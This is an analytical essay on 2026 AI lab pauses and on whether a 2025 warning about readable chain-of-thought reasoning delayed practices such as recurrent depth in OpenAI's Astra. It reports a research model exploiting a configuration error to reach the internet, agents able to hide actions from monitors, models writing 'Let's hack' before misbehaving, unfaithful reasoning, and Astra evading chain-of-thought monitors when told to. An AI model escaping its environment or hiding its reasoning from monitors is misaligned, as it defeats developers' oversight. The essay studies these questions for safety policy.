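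A company's stated reasons for a change don't settle why it acted. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. A company would rather appear to be raising its standards than cleaning up after a failure. It might also prefer not to admit that its staff had pressed it to slow down.

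When the companies decided to pause would be better evidence than when they announced it. If OpenAI decided before 28 July, the published letter can't have been the cause. This may be partly true, because thezvi understood Altman to say, in an interview on the day of the letter, that OpenAI had already halted some work. But OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the letter and presumably read it before it came out, so even a decision made the week before could have been partly influenced by knowing that rivals' senior staff were about to sign it too.

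Internal records could show which explanation is right. If the common-knowledge theory is correct, they should show someone at OpenAI arguing that a pause was safer because Anthropic and Google were now likely to hold back too. If the incidents were enough on their own, the records should contain discussion of faulty isolation and missing monitoring, and little about rivals. The timing slightly favours the second explanation, because neither company seems to have waited for the other to stop. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that its pause had lasted several weeks and that most of the work had resumed, so it had probably started before OpenAI announced its own.

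The break-in may also have caused both the letter's success and the pauses. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited it when he signed. The letter doesn't mention the break-in, but alarm over it probably led people to sign.

The letter could still have made a pause easier to announce. OpenAI used "pacing", a prominent word in the letter, in the title of its August post. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the pause showed what "pacing the frontier" meant in practice, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She took the phrase to mean companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Three weeks earlier, investors might have taken the same announcement as a sign that OpenAI was falling behind.

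There is also some evidence that the letter changed beliefs. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about the world's choices on AI, largely because of it. But he doesn't run an AI company, and thezvi points out that such forecasts change partly just because forecasters learn that so many people were willing to sign.

One reader of thezvi's post thought the July 2026 letter had the wrong target. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him. Most of the staff threatened to leave if the board refused. Many of the managers signed the 2026 letter too, and the signers made no threats.

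The evidence that Amodei's essay changed a rival's conduct is stronger, because Altman credited the essay when he promised to admit evaluators. But admitting evaluators doesn't slow a company down unless they find something.

### Who objected

Before the letter came out, the American government had already used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and had forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. But it showed little interest in slowing AI development. In September Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" and said that only China would benefit from a slowdown.

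Some signatories shared part of that worry. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate quite easily, but feared an arms race with China. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had indicated a desire to work together on safety. Relations between the two countries' companies were poor. Anthropic accused Chinese developers of secretly copying its models' output. A widely shared Chinese post compared the prospect of Anthropic building superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Hindustan Times says only that the post was purportedly by an engineer at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, so the post is little evidence of that company's plans and no evidence of the government's.

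Nvidia earns more when AI companies buy more of its chips to train larger models. Its chief executive signed the White House accord at the end of September, but the accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

Others worried about who would control a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company may keep its advantage if everyone slows down together, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

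Smaller developers have the most to fear from such an arrangement, as Aiden Gomez of Cohere had complained. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed the July letter because he shared this fear. He thought many proposals for a pause would give a few people control of AI, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis would probably be bad. Nadella wanted any slowdown to leave room for models that anyone can download and modify. The programmer Simon Willison describes a July letter that defended such models and that Anthropic did not sign.

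### September and October 2026

On 13 September Altman wrote that companies could start work on shared standards without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. A week later, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

This second pause is further evidence that incidents matter. Altman had publicly agreed on 12 September that companies needed to slow down, but OpenAI stopped training only after another model got out.

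The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident. OpenAI had cut off internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI said it resumed because its safeguards had improved, and it did not make resuming depend on what its rivals were doing, so the assurance game doesn't describe this pause well.

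Anthropic had only partly lifted its pauses by the end of August. It had resumed most of its reinforcement learning and its own tests, but some high-risk training still awaited manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo noted that the company had given no date for letting outsiders resume their tests.

Outside checking had begun to produce results by October. On the 22nd, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

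## The warning about readable AI reasoning, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, 41 researchers, more than half of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta, published a narrower warning than the other AI statements of 2023 to 2026. AI developers can read much of how their models reason, and the researchers feared that certain practices would take away that ability. About 13 months later, one of those practices turned up in a leading model. Of all the AI statements, this one comes closest to being a test of whether a nonbinding warning can delay a practice.

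### Why developers read a model's reasoning

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, the model runs long lists of numbers through a stack of layers, probably about a hundred in the largest models, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each layer does some calculation and passes the result to the layer above. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result can't travel back down the stack. If a problem needs more steps in a row than there are layers, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back in at the bottom to continue.

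Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, based their case on this limit. On a hard enough task, a model has to write some of its reasoning in its chain of thought, and people can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human text. A model planning an elaborate theft of data would therefore probably have to write out part of its plan. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, although they don't need to, and researchers have found some writing "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. A second AI model can read such text and block the action or alert a person.

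A model's written reasoning doesn't contain everything that influences the model. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Shah and Farquhar (2026) argue in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that such omissions tend to occur on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without writing anything.

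Readable reasoning can also mislead. In one British test that Exame reports, an AI monitor missed more violations when it saw another model's full reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI didn't say how many cases the comparison covered, and other researchers have found situations where reading the reasoning helped.

Korbak and colleagues listed several ways in which developers could lose this window. Two are practices that a company can choose to avoid:

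- Training a model on how its reasoning looks. If a developer rewards not only good answers but also reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway.
- Moving the reasoning out of text. A design that lets a model go on reasoning in numbers would remove the need to write anything down.

### A request to "consider the impact"

Eleven of the 41 authors worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Each of these companies could see that senior people at its rivals valued readable reasoning, and that its rivals could see the same about its own staff. But no author listed xAI or a Chinese developer as an employer, and the authors wrote for themselves rather than for their companies.

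"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommended only that developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability. It asked them to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports for new models), and use the results in deciding what to train and release. A developer weighing a design without readable reasoning "might consider whether to proceed". If it released the model, it could explain the decision in the system card.

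The organisers of the 2023 Statement had asked for little so that more people would sign. Korbak and colleagues gave a different reason for avoiding firm commitments. They thought that training a model's reasoning directly might sometimes make the model much safer, and that promising never to do so could rule this out. They also didn't know how much pressure a chain of thought could take before it stopped being informative, so they could hardly have set a firm limit.

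Restraint should be easier here than with most dangers, because some of the harm falls on the company that causes it. A developer that can't read its model's reasoning loses a good way to find faults in its own product. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), who covered Astra's design in Fortune, that the agents' chains of thought were one of the few ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. A company might therefore want to keep reasoning readable even if it didn't trust any of its rivals to do the same.

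In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, repeated the request in a slightly firmer form. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that, "all else equal", developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps. The second recommendation would apply until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers as from its text.

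All else is seldom equal, because companies usually consider a new design when they expect it to be cheaper or better. The forum suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It doesn't say what to do when the gain is large and the reasoning becomes only slightly harder to read, and it adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

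By July 2026 Shah and Farquhar, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, saw "a tentative industry consensus" that readable reasoning is important. They recalled that a couple of years earlier, the view they mostly heard was that chains of thought were too unfaithful to be useful. They believe their team's work, including helping to write the 2025 paper, did much to change this. That is plausible, but they were judging their own influence and called it an impression.

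They also wrote that companies can now preserve this transparency for longer than it would have lasted by default. They credited technical research, including experiments showing that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning. They didn't claim that the paper had led any company to change its plans.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI had a rule against the first practice ten months before the paper appeared. When the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the main aim was to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and a secondary aim was to make the model harder for competitors to copy. OpenAI has since tried to avoid supervising its models' reasoning. The paper can't have caused the rule, but it may have made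 the rule harder to abandon.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken the rule by grading some chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the rule and said it was improving its internal processes. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

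A company that had lost interest in readable reasoning would have had little reason to look for such mistakes or publish them. The 2025 paper may have helped by explaining why such an accident mattered. But this is one company's record, and outsiders know of the accident only because OpenAI reported it. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend that companies publish their models' reasoning, because a company has a motive to tidy up reasoning that its customers can read. Hiding the reasoning removes that motive but also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a breach.

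The rule is also becoming harder to apply. Pachocki points out that recent models reason while they exchange messages with people, other AIs and software tools, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. A company could therefore put some pressure on a model's reasoning without meaning to break the rule.

### Recurrent depth in Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used recurrent depth. Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a four-layer model. Normally, data pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model then writes a token. With recurrent depth, the data might pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. Each token then gets eight steps of processing instead of four, and the extra steps produce no text that a person can read.

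The main attraction of looped models is their lower cost. Kahn reports that in some studies they matched ordinary models while using 50% to 90% less computing power, at a time when business customers were complaining about the price of the best models. That saving is a much bigger temptation than the slight gain in the Frontier Model Forum's example.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* pointed out that Pachocki didn't deny the report. He said in defence that the total depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten explains why this might be reassuring. A four-layer model that loops to a depth of eight can do no more consecutive unwritten reasoning than an ordinary eight-layer model, and nobody had complained when developers added layers, such as when they went from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3.

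OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has, but suppose it has 120 and a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps to work out. The model would have to write something down at least eight times on the way. At a depth of 240, it would have to do so at least four times, and at a depth of 1,000, it could finish before writing anything. On this view, the danger depends on a model's depth, not on whether it has loops. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka also questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought.

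Google DeepMind's researchers had already formalised a similar measure, which they call opaque serial depth. It is roughly the longest run of steps a model can take without producing anything readable. A loop increases it in the same way as extra layers do, so it could help settle arguments about whether a new design still forces a model to write down its reasoning.

Several experts in Kahn's report worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped write the 2025 paper, answered Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. Adding real layers requires building a larger model, but a company that already uses a loop could try running it more times. Outsiders also could not check the factor of two, because OpenAI had not published either model's depth, although Pachocki promised more details later.

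Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a stronger accusation. He wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Adler was defending a stricter norm than anything in the paper or the brief. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to think before adopting such a design, and the Frontier Model Forum had asked them to prefer other designs if all else was equal. OpenAI could claim to have done both.

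### Why Astra became harder to monitor

On 3 September OpenAI published test results that worried critics regardless of the design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The model's reasoning tended to be shorter and to contain less evidence of misbehaviour, and the model was much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, although monitors that could also see its actions usually did better than those that saw only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise the long reasoning that hard tasks require.

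OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because other tests suggested that it was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect safety restrictions. The company also included the bad news among the main points of its *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could do mathematics without writing any reasoning. Astra could solve half of the problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half only when the problems would take a person less than four minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, and it drew no conclusion about the model's overall monitorability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, called Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning "extremely concerning", according to Semafor's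 *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

Astra also had surprising control over its own reasoning. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study in which most models failed when researchers told them to reason in a particular way, such as avoiding a certain word. Reinforcement learning had made models worse at this, which OpenAI found encouraging, but it made Astra better at it. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was still investigating why.

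OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture hadn't caused the difference in control. The denial didn't cover Astra's improved ability to reason without writing, which greater depth might be expected to help.

Pachocki went further on social media, writing that monitoring might become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Days later, in *An Alien Mind*, he gave three reasons: models now work in more complicated settings, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) makes them smarter even when they write nothing.

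The essay *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* accepts that some people had read too much into recurrent depth. Its main complaint is that OpenAI had made chain-of-thought monitoring its primary bet for checking whether its models are safe, and was now admitting that it could rely on that monitoring less and less.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 10 November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indicators: how well a model performs without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that were better at predicting text, or that had certain architectural changes, performed better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Pachocki and colleagues called both indicators imperfect but concluded that models will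 become harder to monitor as developers make them more intelligent.

On these results, OpenAI was right that monitorability can fall for reasons unrelated to architecture, so a company that never used a loop would probably lose some of it anyway. Its critics were also right that some designs can make the loss worse. The study doesn't establish that looping caused much of Astra's decline. OpenAI said depth had at most doubled since GPT-4, whereas Astra's time horizon for unwritten mathematics was almost nine times that of the model just before it. Layers and minutes can't be compared directly, but a jump that large suggests depth was not the only cause.

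Even if the warning had persuaded every company to avoid both practices, their models would therefore still have become harder to monitor, only more slowly.

### Did the paper delay anything?

The paper may have delayed recurrent depth, or at least kept it mild. OpenAI's researchers say the company limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and Pachocki had helped write the warning. But by his own account, he had been trying to protect readable reasoning since o1-preview. He may have joined the paper because he already held this view, much as Kate Adamala had probably decided to stop working on mirror cells before she warned others about them.

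The timing also counts against a long delay. Suppose the chance that some leading company would adopt recurrent depth in a given year was 50% without the paper and 25% if the paper worked. The chance of an adoption within 13 months would then be 53% if the paper had no effect and 27% if it worked. The news about Astra should therefore roughly halve the odds that the paper had an effect of that size. OpenAI must also have chosen the design well before the public heard of it, so the real interval was shorter than 13 months.

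Technical obstacles explain more of the wait. Researchers proposed looping a Transformer's layers in 2018, seven years before the warning, and the idea apparently still took until 2026 to reach a leading model. Astral Codex Ten describes several reasons why companies don't simply loop a model until it has solved the problem:

- A looped layer uses the same knowledge again, so it adds less than a new layer would.
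- Every extra pass uses computing power that the model could have spent on writing more reasoning.
- Models learn to reason in words partly by imitating people, and they have no comparable examples of reasoning in numbers.

These obstacles could explain why OpenAI stopped at a modest depth as well as why it didn't start earlier. If a factor of two gave the best performance for the money, OpenAI gave up nothing by stopping there. Its internal experiments could show whether it held back. If more looping would have made Astra better at the same cost, and OpenAI declined because the reasoning would have become harder to read, that would be restraint. Connecting that restraint to the paper would still require further evidence, such as an internal discussion of what rivals would do.

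Alternatively, the practice may have arrived on schedule, and the paper may have mainly affected what happened afterwards. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published three months before the paper, provides a rough schedule. In it, a fictional American company adopts a much more powerful form of latent reasoning in March 2027. Astra's milder version arrived about six months before that date. One scenario is a poor baseline, but it gives no sign that the practice came late.

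The evidence that the paper gave critics a standard is stronger. Adler could accuse OpenAI in one sentence of crossing a line, without first explaining why readable reasoning matters. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) compared OpenAI's conduct with the paper's requests and pointed out that people on both sides of the dispute came from the groups that wrote the paper. OpenAI's chief scientist replied quickly, with a figure for the model's depth. The requests also allow readers to judge OpenAI point by point.

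| What Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Build tests of monitorability | Introduced a set of tests in December 2025 and released data and code in April 2026 |
| Publish the results in system cards | Published them for Astra and added them to the cards of several older models |
| Use the results when deciding what to release | Released Astra despite the decrease, citing its better behaviour in other tests |
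| Explain a decision to use a design without readable reasoning | Said in the card's monitorability section only that architecture had not caused the change in control |

The last request may not strictly apply, because people can still read most of Astra's written reasoning. The first two were more than a formality. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced the tests and mentioned an industry-wide worry that monitorability might be fragile. In April OpenAI said it was releasing the material partly so that other developers could begin reporting their own results. Because the company had also tested earlier models, readers could see in September that monitorability had fallen. OpenAI had its own reasons to want the tests and might have built them without the warning paper, but that paper made it easier to notice if a company left the results out.

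The evidence therefore fits the second and third readings better than the first. Technical obstacles probably caused most of the delay, and the paper helped outsiders recognise and criticise the practice once it began. For training on the reasoning itself, the paper may have reinforced a rule that OpenAI already had, but OpenAI's record alone can't show what the other developers would have done without the paper.

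Rivals who saw the reaction to Astra might still decide to wait, which would delay recurrent depth from becoming common. Such a delay would be hard to detect because companies rarely publish their designs. As Astral Codex Ten points out, Anthropic could have built an ordinary model just as deep as Astra without anyone noticing. If its rivals don't mention loops over the next year, their silence will be weak evidence that they are holding back.

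European officials may learn more than the public does. TNW reports that OpenAI and the other companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general AI models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. The report must cover evaluations and safeguards, and include random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test. That could help officials check a company's claims about monitorability, but having to report a design doesn't stop a company from using it.

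Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, with "thoughtful technical specifications" and not just political will. OpenAI took a small step in that direction when it wrote in the system card that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. But it didn't say what the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra is to it.

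A limit on opaque serial depth would be precise and would stop a company from adding loops indefinitely, but it would not prevent the loss of monitorability that comes from models getting smarter. A minimum score on published monitorability tests would cover both causes, although a model that can control its reasoning might also distort its score. Using both would give rivals a definite standard to match and give critics a standard that OpenAI itself had set.
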